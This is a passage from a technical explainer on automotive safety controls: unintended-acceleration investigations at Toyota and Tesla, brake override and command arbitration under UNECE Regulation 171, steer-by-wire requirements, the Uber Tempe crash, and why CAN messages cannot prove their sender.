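It also concluded that no check outside the steering controller can make this safe. An external device could watch the angle of the steering wheel and try to limit how fast it turns, but it would depend on a sensor that carmakers did not design for that responsibility and that can give false readings. According to Infineon, stability control needs the steering angle sensor but basic power steering does not. The steering controller measures the motor's position and current directly, so it can restrict the turning rate without relying on a message from elsewhere in the car.

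Designers should treat the speed reading as part of the limit and protect it to the same standard. A steering controller often receives the speed from the brake controller, which calculates it from sensors at the four wheels. Having four sensors protects well against the failure of one, but not against an error in the single value the brake controller sends. Comparing that value with the speed of the engine or drive motor provides a check from a different source. The steering controller can also reject impossible changes, such as a drop from 100 to 8 km/h in a tenth of a second.

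Wrong but plausible readings are harder to detect than missing ones. *Simulation-based Safety Assessment of High-level Reliability Models* (2020) analyses a steering controller, based on a Thyssenkrupp design, in which a microcontroller uses three redundant sensors. Each sensor can either shut down or drift, which means it keeps sending readings but they become wrong. If the microcontroller uses the wrong readings, the driver may be unable to control the steering. Two good sensors can outvote one that drifts, but the protection is weaker if two drift in the same direction, for example because both are overheating.

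The controller also needs a rule for when its speed readings disagree. Using the highest reading gives the lowest torque limit, which best protects the driver against being overpowered. If that reading is wrong, the steering may be heavy in a car park and lane centering may not have enough torque for a bend. The controller should therefore warn the driver and reduce the assistance gradually, so that the change does not surprise the driver mid-bend.

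## What investigations of unintended acceleration found

Complaints of sudden unintended acceleration help show how well the protections in drive controllers work on the road. The two largest disputes concern Toyota, between 2009 and 2013, and Tesla, since 2019. US investigators found no electronic cause in either case, but an Oklahoma jury sided with plaintiffs who blamed Toyota's software. Most complaints involve cars under manual control, but the same drive controllers also carry out requests from driver-assistance systems.

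### Toyota and the NASA study

In August 2009, a Lexus sped out of control near San Diego and crashed, killing an off-duty police officer and three relatives. A floor mat had trapped the accelerator pedal. Toyota, which makes Lexus cars, recalled millions of vehicles because mats could trap the pedal or the pedal itself could stick. Some owners said neither fault explained what had happened to them and suspected the electronic throttle.

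NHTSA asked engineers from NASA, the US space agency, to investigate. They worked for about ten months and published their findings in *National Highway Traffic Safety Administration Toyota Unintended Acceleration Investigation* (2011). They analysed more than 280,000 lines of software, exposed cars to electromagnetic interference and took apart pedals from cars whose owners had complained. According to a National Academies review of NHTSA's work, the agency meanwhile searched its whole complaint database and analysed warranty data and crash investigations. Engineers also tested cars at NHTSA's research centre in Ohio to see whether the faults they had hypothesised could occur in real conditions.

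The NASA team could make the throttle open wide by creating two faults in the pedal sensors at once, but only with electrical values that made the two false readings match in the way the computer expected. In one owner's pedal, the team found that a tin whisker, a hair-thin metal filament that can grow from tin plating, had connected the two sensor signals. That fault disturbed the car's response to the pedal but did not make the car accelerate out of control. The team could not find a software error that opened the throttle by itself, or a real crash that matched the double fault.

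The U.S. Department of Transportation announced that the studies had found no electronic cause of dangerous unintended acceleration in Toyotas, and no mechanical causes beyond the sticking and trapped pedals. NASA's conclusion was more cautious. Its engineers had identified a second theoretical cause, a malfunction in the main processor that would open the throttle while the engine otherwise ran normally. They found no such malfunction, but wrote that the lack of proof did not rule out the system as a cause, because no realistic amount of testing could show that such complex software had no errors.

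The *Toyota Quality Report*, by a panel that reviewed quality and safety for Toyota, says the two agencies' work revealed no electronic or software problems that "could have resulted in" unintended acceleration. This is a stronger claim than NASA's, which was that it had found no evidence that such a problem did cause it. Safety Research & Strategies (2011), a firm critical of the investigation, objected that NHTSA had made it extremely difficult for independent experts to learn how the agencies reached their conclusions. The objection does not show that NASA was wrong, but it explains why the study did not end the argument.

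### Bookout v. Toyota

In September 2007, Jean Bookout was leaving an Oklahoma highway in a 2005 Toyota Camry when she could not stop the car. Her passenger, Barbara Schwarz, died of her injuries, and Bookout spent two months recovering, according to Safety Research & Strategies' *Sudden Unintended Acceleration*. In the lawsuit that followed, the plaintiffs' experts gained access to Toyota's source code, and in October 2013 they told a jury what they had found.

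The throttle computer ran several programs, called tasks, which took turns on one processor. One task calculated how far to open the throttle and also ran many of the error checks. Michael Barr, a specialist in embedded software, testified that corrupted memory could stop this task while the others carried on. The throttle could then stay open at its last calculated position, and the checks inside the task would stop too, which is the weakness of any grade 1 limit.

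Barr and the other main software witness, Philip Koopman of Carnegie Mellon University, also criticised the protections outside that task. Barr said that a routine driven by the processor's clock kept resetting the watchdog timer even after other tasks had stopped, so the watchdog could detect that the processor had frozen but not that a single task had stopped. A second chip monitored the main processor, but Koopman pointed out that the signals from both pedal sensors passed through one converter on that chip. A fault in that converter could corrupt both readings, which is a common-cause failure.

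According to Barr, the second chip might detect that the task had stopped only when the driver pressed or released the brake. A driver who was already braking when the task stopped might have to release the pedal before the chip reacted, which few people would do in a car that was accelerating out of control.

The plaintiffs' side tested this on Camrys by stopping the task, and the throttle stayed open. Barr added that NASA had wrongly believed the 2005 Camry's memory had circuits to detect and correct errors. If Barr was right, NASA had underestimated how easily memory corruption could stop a task.

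Toyota denied that its software had caused the crash. Its lawyers argued that Bookout had pressed the accelerator instead of the brake, and that nobody had shown the alleged failure occurring in her car. The jury found Toyota liable and awarded $3 million in compensation. It also found that the company had acted with reckless disregard, which allowed punitive damages, but the parties settled before the jury could set an amount. Toyota said it strongly disagreed with the verdict.

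The jury found, on the evidence in one civil case, that a defect had more likely than not caused one crash. The verdict did not identify the error that stopped the task, and corrupted memory would have left no trace once the car was switched off. It also did not require NHTSA or other courts to reach the same conclusion. The tests showed that the throttle could stay open when a task stopped, but not how often a task would stop unless an expert caused it to.

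The experts' criticism of the monitoring is stronger evidence than the verdict because it does not depend on what happened in Bookout's car. E-Gas avoids much of the weakness they described by keeping the torque check separate from the function it checks.

### Pressing the wrong pedal

The usual alternative explanation is pedal misapplication, in which a driver presses the accelerator believing it is the brake. For example, a driver who turns to look behind may put a foot down slightly to the right of where they intended. When the car speeds up, the driver presses harder on what still seems to be the brake, and it seems to them that the car is accelerating by itself and the brakes have failed. Even an honest and detailed account from the driver therefore cannot establish which pedal they pressed.

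A petition in December 2019 asked NHTSA to recall all Tesla Model S, Model X and Model 3 cars. With later additions, it cited 232 complaints, 203 of which reported crashes. NHTSA's *Denial of Motor Vehicle Defect Petition* (2021) explains why the agency refused. The agency reviewed 217 crashes and set six aside as unrelated. Of the other 211, 86% occurred in car parks, driveways and similar places, and nearly all happened within three seconds of when the alleged acceleration began.

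NHTSA had video or data from the car for 118 of the 217 crashes. In 97% of the unintended-acceleration crashes it could analyse, the accelerator reading reached at least 85%. The cars recorded no braking in 90% of these crashes, and in the rest the driver braked less than a second before impact. The agency found no case in which motor torque did not match the accelerator reading. About 51% of the crashes happened in the driver's first six months with the car.

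The last figure is consistent with drivers being unfamiliar with the controls, but electronic parts can also fail early in a car's life. The braking figure is harder to reconcile with an electronic fault. A fault in the accelerator circuit could make a car surge, but it would not stop the driver from pressing the brake. A Tesla's brake pedal operates a hydraulic system independent of the motor control, and NHTSA knew of no proposed fault that would disable both at once.

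One of the six excluded crashes involved a Tesla with adaptive cruise control on. The car had stopped behind another vehicle at a red light and then moved unexpectedly. NHTSA did not count this as sudden unintended acceleration, so its conclusion about pedals does not cover cases where a driving computer wrongly commands the motor to move the car.

### Why the recorded data is disputed

The case for driver error depends heavily on the recorded position of the accelerator pedal, and critics suspect the electronics that produce that record. In a Tesla, the drive unit converts the pedal sensors' voltages into numbers and sends the result over the CAN bus. The car's data log stores it, and so does the event data recorder, which saves the last seconds before a crash. If the number is wrong when it leaves the drive unit, both records contain the same error, so agreement between them confirms that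 the number was recorded correctly but not that the driver pressed the pedal.

The recorders also make errors. NHTSA found that reports from several Model 3 recorders showed acceleration with the wrong sign, so that a car gaining speed appeared to be slowing. In one crash, the event data recorder missed a late press of the brake that the log had captured. Ronald Belt, an engineer who has written several papers on the subject, had analysed the same crash and proposed that a faulty brake light switch had made the brake pedal act like an accelerator. According to NHTSA, he arrived at this idea because he relied on the reversed figures.

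There have been similar arguments over Toyota's recorders. In 2015, a petitioner told NHTSA that data from three accidents showed "a troubling similarity" between cars that had surged at low speed, but the agency denied that petition too.

Evidence that does not come from the pedal sensors is therefore more useful than a second copy of their readings. In the crash that Belt analysed, the driver said the car had stopped in front of her garage and then accelerated while she waited for the door to open. Video from the car's front camera confirmed the surge but showed that the car never stopped and that the garage doors stayed closed. Because the camera faced forward, it could not show which pedal she was pressing, if any.

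In a second crash, the force of the driver's foot appears to have damaged the accelerator pedal assembly during the impact, which suggests that the foot was on that pedal. The controller cut the motor's torque to zero within 0.04 seconds of detecting the damage, so the protection against a faulty pedal sensor worked in that case.

The petitioner emphasized a case in which a Model S moved down a driveway after its owner had parked it and got out, so nobody could have been pressing a pedal. NHTSA concluded that the car had slid. The driveway was steep and covered in fresh snow, the car stopped each time it reached the level street, and the log showed no torque from either motor. The slope and the snow support NHTSA's conclusion even without the log.

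Such evidence exists for only a few crashes. A camera aimed at the pedals, or a separate switch that recorded contact with the accelerator through its own circuit, would provide it for many more. It would also protect drivers, since it could confirm their accounts of the crash.

### The Tesla petition of 2023

A new petition in 2023 asked NHTSA to reconsider its 2021 decision. According to the agency's *Sudden Unintended Acceleration* (2023), the petitioner argued that brief, heavy demands on the cars' 12-volt electrical system could have caused some or all of the earlier incidents. The case eventually covered an estimated 2.2 million cars from model years 2013 to 2023.

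In *Tesla Model 3 Susceptibility to Sudden Unintended Acceleration*, Belt (2023) theorizes that a dip in supply voltage could make an untouched accelerator pedal appear fully pressed. The two pedal sensors give a small voltage even when nobody is touching the pedal, and the computer corrects their readings using a reference voltage that it measures from time to time. If a large current, for example to the power steering motor in a tight turn, makes the supply voltage dip during that measurement, the computer registers a low reference voltage and multiplies both pedal readings to compensate.

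The computer would not detect an error that multiplied both sensor readings by the same number, because the ratio it checks would not change. The false reading would also go into the log and the event data recorder, so these records would seem to prove that the driver had pressed the accelerator. Belt says the pedal monitor is on the same chip as the motor control, while NHTSA had described it as a separate processor. Even a separate processor would miss the error if it received the same corrected readings.

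The pattern of crashes gives the theory some support. The agency's 2021 review found that in most of them the steering wheel was turned 180 degrees or more, which is when the power steering motor needs a lot of current. But drivers also steer sharply when they park, which is when they move between the pedals most often, so the pattern also fits the explanation that they pressed the wrong pedal.

Other details fit the theory less well. By Belt's figures, the voltage from an untouched pedal is about 17% of that from a fully pressed one. To make an untouched pedal appear 85 to 100% pressed, the computer would have to multiply the reading by about 5.2 to 5.9. A smaller error would give a partial reading, while a larger one would take the voltage above its normal maximum, at which point the software, by Belt's own description, limits torque. Voltage dips of varying depth should therefore produce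 many crashes with readings of 40 or 60%. In NHTSA's sample, 97% of the readings were 85% or more, which is what a driver pressing hard on the wrong pedal would produce.

Timing is another difficulty for the theory. Belt writes that the error would last until the next calibration, possibly minutes later. In the garage crash, the accelerator reading rose from zero to 88% in about a second and was back at zero 0.9 seconds before impact. The brake came on half a second after that. We would expect this sequence from a driver who noticed they were pressing the wrong pedal and switched to the brake. Under the theory, a new calibration would have had to correct the error just before the driver braked.

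Belt inferred the calibration step from measurements that electronics enthusiasts had made on a salvaged Tesla drive unit and from the chip manufacturer's recommendations. To test it directly, one could lower the supply voltage at the relevant moment on a working unit and see whether the pedal reading rises while an independent instrument shows that the pedal has not moved.

NHTSA denied the petition on 4 December 2026. Lee-Jones (2026), in *NHTSA Rejects Tesla Sudden Acceleration Recall Petition*, reports that the agency considered the petition, further material submitted up to mid-2025, consumer complaints and information from Tesla, and found "no basis to correlate the petitioner's hypothesis" with the reports of sudden acceleration. Claims Journal's *Recall of 2.2 Million Tesla Vehicles Over Acceleration Claims Rejected* (2026) adds that the agency thought driver error was the likely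 cause of the cited incidents. The number of incidents it analysed is less certain. 凤凰网's *查了三年半 还是认为是驾驶员操作失误！美国驳回220万辆特斯拉召回申请* (2026) gives 23, all under manual control with neither Autopilot nor FSD in use.

The denial is good evidence that this theory does not explain the reported crashes. Its quoted wording concerns only the link between the theory and the reports, so it does not rule out that a voltage dip could corrupt a pedal reading. If the incidents were all under manual control, the review also does not apply to acceleration that FSD or Autopilot requests.

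### Brake-throttle override

Accelerator pedals trapped in Toyota cars drew attention to a simple protection called brake-throttle override. When the controller detects that both pedals are pressed, it cuts drive power. If a floor mat is holding the accelerator down, the driver can brake as usual without working against engine power.

When a Tesla driver presses both pedals, the car's response depends on which was pressed first, according to NHTSA. If the accelerator was first, or the two were pressed within 100 milliseconds of each other, the motor's torque falls to zero. If the driver presses the accelerator while already braking, the controller limits the motor to 250 newton-metres and 50 kilowatts. The driver can then hold the car still with 85 to 170 newtons of force on the brake pedal, depending on the model. That is about the weight of 9 to 17 kilograms, well within most drivers' strength.

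Brake override is normally software, so if it were part of a task that had stopped, as in the failure Barr described, it would stop too. It also needs a reliable brake signal that does not pass through the same circuits as the accelerator reading. If the software is running and has such a signal, it protects against a false accelerator reading as well as a trapped pedal, because it works the same way whatever caused the reading.

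Campaigners had asked for something similar long before the Toyota crashes. NHTSA (2000) records a 1999 petition's complaint that cars had no true failsafe against sudden acceleration. After the NASA study, the U.S. Department of Transportation said NHTSA was considering a rule to require override, which it hoped to propose by the end of 2011. The agency published its proposal in April 2012 but did not make it a requirement. By then, most carmakers had begun to fit override voluntarily, which weakened the case for a rule but left each company to design its own version.

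Override does nothing for a driver who presses only the accelerator, because the controller detects no conflict between the pedals. In the Tesla crashes that NHTSA analysed in 2021, 90% of drivers never braked, and the others braked in the last second. If a driver moving at 8 km/h presses the wrong pedal and the car accelerates at 4 m/s², after one second it is travelling at about 22 km/h and has covered about four metres, which may be all the space available in a car park.

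To prevent that crash, the car must detect that the driver has probably made a mistake. Tesla's Pedal Misapplication Mitigation software uses the car's sensors to look for an obstacle ahead and cuts the motor's torque if a hard press of the accelerator seems unintended. NHTSA found that it had activated in about 13% of the crashes with log data. Tesla designed the original version for cars moving straight towards an obstacle, but most of the crashes involved sharp steering. The figure also leaves out any crashes the software prevented, so it does not measure how well the software works overall.

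Another approach is to make the mistake less likely. Since the late 1980s, many automatic cars have had an interlock that requires the driver to press the brake before selecting a gear. Lakafossis, an accident investigator, says this made acceleration crashes caused by driver error rare. He argues that these crashes have returned with electric cars, partly because drivers can slow down by easing off the accelerator and so use the brake less. In his petition, he asked that Teslas require drivers to take their foot off the pedals occasionally and to press the brake before the car stops completely.

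NHTSA denied that petition in March 2026. Its *Defect Petition Interlock Request* (2026) notes that most makers of electric cars offer this kind of one-pedal driving. The agency found only a handful of collisions that might fit the claim, and vehicle data showed that those cars had responded correctly to their drivers. It also knew of no evidence that the proposed interlock would have prevented the collisions. NHTSA considered whether Teslas have a defect that sets them apart, so its decision leaves open whether one-pedal driving makes drivers of electric cars in general more likely to press the wrong pedal.

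## Which command wins when driver, emergency braking and assistance disagree

A driver, a driver-assistance system and an emergency braking system can all send commands to the same car at once. Arbitration, the rule that decides which command an actuator carries out, is usually software in the brake, steering or drive controller. A mistake in that rule can cancel a protection that works correctly on its own.

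Braking is the easiest case. Suppose the driver brakes at 2 m/s², adaptive cruise control requests 3 and emergency braking requests 8. The brake controller can take the largest request. If it always used the driver's request instead, a light touch on the pedal would weaken an emergency stop.

Steering requests can point in opposite directions, so the largest is not necessarily the right one. The driver and the motor also act on the same mechanism, so their torques combine. Ignoring ordinary power assistance, if the motor applies 3 newton-metres to the left and the driver applies 5 to the right, the net torque is only 2 to the right. The driver's full 5 newton-metres take effect only once the controller has detected the driver's effort and reduced the motor's torque to zero.

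A conflict between the accelerator and emergency braking is harder to settle. Emergency braking systems generally let the driver cancel them with a deliberate action, such as pressing the accelerator to the floor, because the driver may know that the alarm is false. But a driver who has mistaken the accelerator for the brake makes the same movement.

### Override and bypass

Driver override is a safety function, and many of the limits on a level 2 system exist to keep it possible. It differs from a bypass, even though the car may do something that the assistance system is forbidden to do. Suppose the system may apply at most 3 newton-metres of steering torque, and the driver turns the wheel with 6 to avoid a lorry. The limit has not failed, because it applies only to the software.

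In a bypass, a command takes effect without the limit meant to apply to it. A computer's command can bypass a limit and also gain the driver's priority if the controller mistakes it for the driver's input. A device that alters the steering torque sensor's signal can cause this mistake. Arbitration therefore depends on trustworthy signals about what the driver is doing.

### The driver's priority under Regulation 171

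UNECE's Regulation 171 lets a level 2 system stay active during an override as long as the driver's input has priority. The amended text, the 01 series (Official Journal of the European Union, 2025), keeps most of the original rules but changes what may happen after the driver brakes.

| Conflict | Original text | 01 series |
|---|---|---|
| Driver brakes harder than the system | Driver has priority; speed control waits for a separate action by the driver | Driver has priority; speed control may resume by itself after milder braking |
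| Driver accelerates harder than the system | Driver has priority; speed control then resumes under the current cap | Same |
| Driver steers against the system | Driver has priority, with at most 50 newtons of effort | Same, and most manoeuvres in progress must end |
| Emergency braking is on while the system is active | The system may not switch it off or suppress it | Same |

Fifty newtons is about the weight of 5 kilograms. At the rim of a steering wheel with a radius of 19 centimetres, it produces 9.5 newton-metres, roughly three times the 3 newton-metre cap that Becker and colleagues gave as an example. A system can therefore comply with the regulation and still resist the driver firmly. If the threshold were very low, a hand resting on the wheel could end the steering assistance without the driver noticing. The regulation allows the driver to make small corrections, such as avoiding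 a pothole, while the system keeps steering.

The effort needed matters less if the driver's hands are not on the wheel. The 01 series allows hands-free driving on motorways at up to 130 km/h. The manufacturer must then assume that a driver needs at least one second to respond to an alert and take hold of the wheel, unless it can show that specific measures keep the car controllable. In that second, a car steering wrongly at the regulation's sideways limits would move about 0.8 metres to the side.

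The new braking rule applies when the driver's braking reduces speed by no more than 30 km/h in two seconds, an average deceleration of up to 4.2 m/s², which is firmer than most everyday braking. A driver might slow from 100 to 75 km/h for debris the system has not detected, release the pedal and find the car speeding up again. The acceleration must build gradually and stay controllable, but the driver has to notice it. After harder braking, the system must wait for the driver, although it may still act to keep a suitable distance from other road users.

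A reasonable argument for the change is that, under the original rule, a driver who brakes briefly and forgets to switch speed control back on may expect the car to slow for traffic when it will not. comma.ai's filter takes the stricter approach and ends openpilot's permission to control the car at any press of the brake.

### A cap on the system, not on the car

Under the regulation's accelerator rule, the driver can exceed a speed cap. If the cap is 50 km/h and the driver accelerates to 70 km/h, the system is allowed to keep steering. When the driver releases the pedal, speed control resumes and brings the car back to 50 km/h.

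The cap has worked correctly throughout, because it restricts only the system, not the driver. A record of a car travelling at 70 with the system on therefore doesn't prove that the cap failed. An investigator also has to establish whether the driver was pressing the accelerator.

The 01 series makes the driver's priority more explicit for hands-free driving. If the system can restrict acceleration to stay within its operating limits, the driver must be able to override that restriction. If the driver accelerates past those limits, the system must prompt the driver to put their hands on the wheel or take direct control.

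This priority creates a problem at a country's highest legal speed, above which the system must not assist. If that speed is 130 km/h and the driver accelerates to 140 with their hands off the wheel, ending steering assistance immediately would leave nobody steering. Both versions of the regulation therefore require the manufacturer to keep the car controllable in this situation, and give the example of continuing steering assistance while the driver's hands are off the wheel.

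### Emergency braking and assistance

A car with a level 2 system approved under Regulation 171 must also have automatic emergency braking. The assistance system may become active only if the emergency system works, and it may not suppress emergency braking that is switched on. If an emergency intervention stops the car, the assistance system may not drive off again without input from the driver.

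The rule is looser for steering. The assistance system may suppress an emergency steering function if the regulations on that function allow it. This is probably because two braking requests are easy to combine, whereas two steering requests may point in opposite directions.

Manufacturers must describe in detail to the approval authority which system has priority over which, and any case where one suppresses another. The requirement is useful because separate teams or suppliers often develop emergency braking and assistance, and each system can pass its own tests while nobody has decided what the brakes should do when both send commands.

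### What physically backs the driver

In a conventional car, the driver has physical control of the brakes through the pedal's hydraulic link, and of the steering through the column as long as the steering motor does not overpower the driver. The electronic accelerator has no such physical link, which is acceptable because a car that loses the pedal's signal only loses drive, and the driver can still brake.

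The driver can use the hydraulic link to brake harder than the computer, but it can't be used to release brakes that the computer is applying. To cancel unwanted braking, the driver has to press the accelerator or a button and rely on software to respond. Limits on how hard an assistance system may brake are therefore important even in a car whose brakes have a full mechanical back-up.

In normal operation, a brake-by-wire system uses a sensor to read the pedal and a computer to operate the brakes, so the driver's braking becomes a request alongside those from cruise control and emergency braking. The driver's request has priority only because the arbitration software grants it. Many designs keep a hydraulic connection that opens when the electronics fail. Designs that replace the fluid with an electric motor at each wheel have no such backup, so they need duplicate sensors, computers and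 power supplies.

A hydraulic back-up is most reliable when the electronics fail completely, since valves can open by themselves when they lose power. If a working computer misreads the pedal, something has to detect the error before the back-up can help.

### Steer-by-wire and ISO 19725

Steer-by-wire removes the mechanical connection between the steering wheel and the front wheels. A sensor reads the angle of the steering wheel, one actuator turns the front wheels, and another applies torque to the steering wheel so the driver feels resistance. ISO's *Road vehicles — Steer-by-wire systems* (ISO 19725, 2026) sets minimum safety requirements for these systems in cars and light commercial vehicles. According to its introduction, there is no experience yet of widespread use in mass-produced cars.

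For ordinary power steering, the safe state is off, because the driver can still steer by hand, but switching off a steer-by-wire system would leave the driver with no steering. The standard therefore requires the car to remain steerable after an electrical fault, including a fault in its power supply or communication network. The system has to isolate the faulty part and keep working until the car has slowed to 10 km/h or less and warned the driver. Slowing from 100 to 10 km/h at 2.5 m/s² takes ten seconds and about 150 metres, and the back-up has to provide steering throughout.

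The steering system cannot reach this safe state alone because it does not control the car's speed. The driver or another system has to slow the car. If steering fails completely and automatic braking still works, the standard requires the car to brake automatically to a standstill. One reason not to leave this to the driver is that drivers who lost steering in the past tended to turn the wheel further instead of braking immediately.

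ISO assigns ASIL D to three of the faults it covers: steering that moves by itself, loss of steering, and a jammed steering wheel. Loss of the resistance the driver feels gets at least ASIL B. In an ordinary car, a sudden loss of power assistance usually rates only ASIL B, because the driver can still steer through the column.

Steer-by-wire also creates a new way for a fault to be mistaken for a driver's command. If the motor that provides resistance wrongly turns the steering wheel, the angle sensor registers a movement the driver did not make, and the front wheels may follow it. The standard lists this among the possible causes of self-steering.

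ISO 19725 covers manual driving with the driver holding the wheel. It has no requirements for automated steering and does not address the misuse of hands-free driving, so it does not specify how a steer-by-wire car should arbitrate between the driver and lane centering. In countries that apply Regulation 171, the 50-newton limit still applies to the effort at the steering wheel. But in a steer-by-wire car, the driver could turn the wheel easily while faulty arbitration software kept the front wheels on the course set by lane centering. A good override test would therefore measure how the front wheels respond as well as how hard the driver has to pull.

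### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car operated by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed a 49-year-old woman in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across a road with a speed limit of 45 miles per hour (72 km/h), away from any crosswalk. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, published its technical findings in *Vehicle Automation Report* and its conclusions in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

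The car was a 2017 Volvo XC90 to which Uber had added an experimental automated driving system. The system performed the whole driving task on routes Uber had mapped, so it did more than a level 2 system. But a test operator in the driver's seat had to watch the road and intervene in an emergency, much as the driver of a car with a level 2 system must.

Volvo had equipped the car with forward collision warning and automatic emergency braking. Both worked while a person was driving but switched off automatically when the operator engaged Uber's experimental system. Volvo had given Uber the access that made this possible.

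The companies gave two reasons for removing one of the two systems that could send braking commands. Uber's radars used the same frequencies as Volvo's, so either system was likely to misinterpret the other's signals. The car's brake module also had no arbitration rule for assigning priority if Volvo's emergency braking and Uber's system both sent commands.

That decision meant that one system suppressed another, by design and with Volvo's cooperation. It was not a driver override, because the operator did not choose it, nor strictly a bypass, because no command got around a limit. The NTSB found that Uber had removed a layer of protection by not replacing the full capabilities of Volvo's systems.

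### Uber's limits on braking

Uber's software limited braking to 7 m/s² and its rate of change, or jerk, to 5 m/s³. It treated any situation that required exceeding either limit as an emergency. In an emergency, it first suppressed its planned braking for one second while it checked the hazard and looked for another path, or until the operator took over. It gave the operator no alert when that second began.

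If the danger remained after the second had passed, the software braked as hard as the two limits allowed, provided that would still avoid the collision. If that would not be enough, the software sounded an alert and began to slow the car gradually. It would not brake at the maximum just to make a collision less severe.

| Seconds before impact | Speed | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 71 km/h | Radar detects the woman, and the software classifies her as a vehicle |
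| 5.2 to 2.5 | 72 km/h | The classification changes repeatedly between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object, none of them predicted to enter the car's path |
| 1.5 | 70 km/h | The software detects an unknown object partly in the lane and plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | 70 km/h | The software predicts a bicycle fully in the car's path and suppresses braking |
| 0.2 | 65 km/h | Suppression ends, an alert sounds and the software plans a gradual slowdown |
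| 0.02 | 63 km/h | The operator takes the steering wheel, which disengages the system |

The car slowed gradually before the impact because it was approaching a planned right turn. It is unclear whether the slowdown began before the operator took over. The operator braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

The software recognised the danger so late partly because it discarded an object's earlier positions whenever it reclassified the object. Without those positions, it could not determine that the woman was moving steadily across the road. It never classified her as a pedestrian, and its design did not account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk.

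Turning the wheel disengaged the system immediately, as designed, but the operator did so too late because they had been streaming a television show on a phone. They had looked down about six seconds before the crash and up again about one second before it. The NTSB gave this distraction as the probable cause and concluded that an attentive operator would likely have had time to avoid the collision or reduce its severity. Contributing factors included Uber's poor risk assessment and weak oversight of its operators. The agency did not name the braking design in its statement of probable cause, but found that designing the system not to brake when a crash was unavoidable had made testing more dangerous.

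### What the limits cost

The NTSB's speeds and times allow a rough estimate of how much the jerk limit alone would have reduced braking. The estimate, which is not an NTSB finding, assumes that braking began 1.2 seconds before impact, without suppression, and that the brakes responded without delay. It ignores the slight slowing for the turn.

At 5 m/s³, braking takes 7 ÷ 5 = 1.4 seconds to reach 7 m/s², longer than the time that remained. After 1.2 seconds, deceleration would have reached 6 m/s², and the car would have slowed by ½ × 5 × 1.2² = 3.6 metres per second, or 13 km/h.

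Uber later raised the jerk limit to 20 m/s³. At that rate, braking reaches 7 m/s² in 0.35 seconds, during which the car loses ½ × 20 × 0.35² = 1.2 metres per second. In the remaining 0.85 seconds it loses another 7 × 0.85 = 6 metres per second. The total is 7.2 metres per second, or 26 km/h, twice the loss under the old limit.

The difference at impact would have been even larger, because a car that brakes harder takes longer to reach the point of impact and so has more time to slow down. The car was about 22 metres from the woman when suppression began. Braking over that distance, it would have hit her at about 56 km/h under the old limit and about 37 km/h under the new one. The car has less than half as much kinetic energy at the lower speed.

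The suppression limited braking even more, because it left only 0.2 seconds to brake. In that time the car could have slowed by about 0.4 km/h under the old jerk limit and 1.4 km/h under the new one. Raising the jerk limit without ending the suppression would have made almost no difference in this crash.

The 7 m/s² cap also mattered. Police determined that the car could brake at an average of 0.92 g, or about 9 m/s², on that stretch of road. At that rate, it would have needed about 21 metres to stop from 70 km/h, plus a couple more while the brakes built up pressure. Full braking would therefore have come close to preventing the collision.

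Earlier recognition would have made all of these limits irrelevant. The car was about 110 metres from the woman when its radar first detected her, and ordinary braking at 3 m/s² would have stopped it in about 65 metres. But emergency braking is meant for failures such as late recognition, so late recognition does not excuse limits that made emergency braking ineffective.

### When a limit causes harm

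Uber set these limits because it was concerned that its developmental system would detect hazards that did not exist and brake or swerve violently. Between September 2016 and the Tempe crash, its test cars were in 37 crashes and incidents while driving themselves, and in 25 of these another vehicle rear-ended the test car. The NTSB does not attribute those collisions to false alarms, but they show that a test car that brakes unexpectedly can be at risk of being hit from behind.

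The more serious mistake was that when the necessary braking exceeded a limit, the software withheld hard braking altogether and relied on the operator. It could have trimmed the command, as Autoware's command gate does, and braked at up to 7 m/s². Blocking an excessive steering command often makes sense because the command itself may be dangerous. But blocking a command to brake for a person in the road removes the protection, while trimming it keeps most of the benefit.

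Relying on the operator would have been more defensible if the software had alerted them when suppression began. Even with an alert, one second would have left little time to look up, understand the situation and brake. The design depended on the operator already watching, and Uber had stopped putting a second operator in its test cars.

UNECE Regulation 171, which covers level 2 systems, takes the opposite approach to Uber's by requiring a system that detects a risk of collision to aim to avoid the collision or reduce its severity. It does not cover systems like Uber's, which are meant to perform the whole driving task. UNECE's members adopted a separate regulation for those in June 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

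### Changes after the crash

Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash, and Arizona's governor suspended its permission to test there a week later. In December 2018, Uber resumed testing on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, at no more than 25 miles per hour (40 km/h). By then it had ended the suppression, raised the jerk limit and allowed emergency braking even when braking could only make a crash less severe. The software also kept an object's earlier positions when its classification changed. Uber put a second operator back in the car and began monitoring operators' attention in real time.

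Volvo's collision warning and emergency braking now stayed on while Uber's system was driving. Uber moved its radars to a different frequency and worked with Volvo on a priority rule for the brakes that determines which system prevails depending on the circumstances. Within nine months, the companies had engineered solutions to both of the problems that were the original reasons for switching off Volvo's systems.

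Uber ran the sensor data from the crash through software from September 2018. The company reported that this newer version would have recognised the woman as a pedestrian at about 88 metres and begun braking more than four seconds before the original time of impact. The result is encouraging, but the evidence is limited because Uber ran the test itself on a crash its engineers had already studied.

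Uber also told the NTSB that false alarms had not increased after it removed the suppression. That result applies only to driving at up to 25 miles per hour, where a car braking at 7 m/s² stops in about nine metres. At 45 miles per hour it needs about 29 metres, and a driver following too closely has much less chance of avoiding a collision when a false alarm makes the car brake.

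## Unauthorised commands, altered software and the protections against them

A priority rule for the brakes or steering depends on each command coming from the system it appears to come from. On the network most cars use for these commands, the receiving controller often cannot confirm which system sent them.

### Why a CAN message has no proven sender

A classic CAN message consists mainly of an identifier, up to eight bytes of data and a checksum. The identifier gives the message's subject, such as wheel speed or requested steering torque, and its priority on the bus, but it does not prove which unit sent the message. Every unit on the bus receives every message and uses the ones it needs.

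The sender calculates the checksum from the rest of the message. The receiver repeats the calculation and discards the message if the results differ. This works well against electrical interference, which changes bits at random. But the calculation uses no secret, so a unit sending a false message can attach a correct checksum to it. Carmakers often add a counter that reveals messages lost or repeated by accident, but it doesn't protect against a deliberate sender either.

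The design was reasonable when only the carmaker's own units shared the network and most messages carried measurements. Then cars gained mobile connections, and their steering and brakes began to accept commands over the network for functions such as automatic parking and lane centering. A false message that might once have put a wrong figure on the dashboard could now steer or brake the car.

### The Jeep recall

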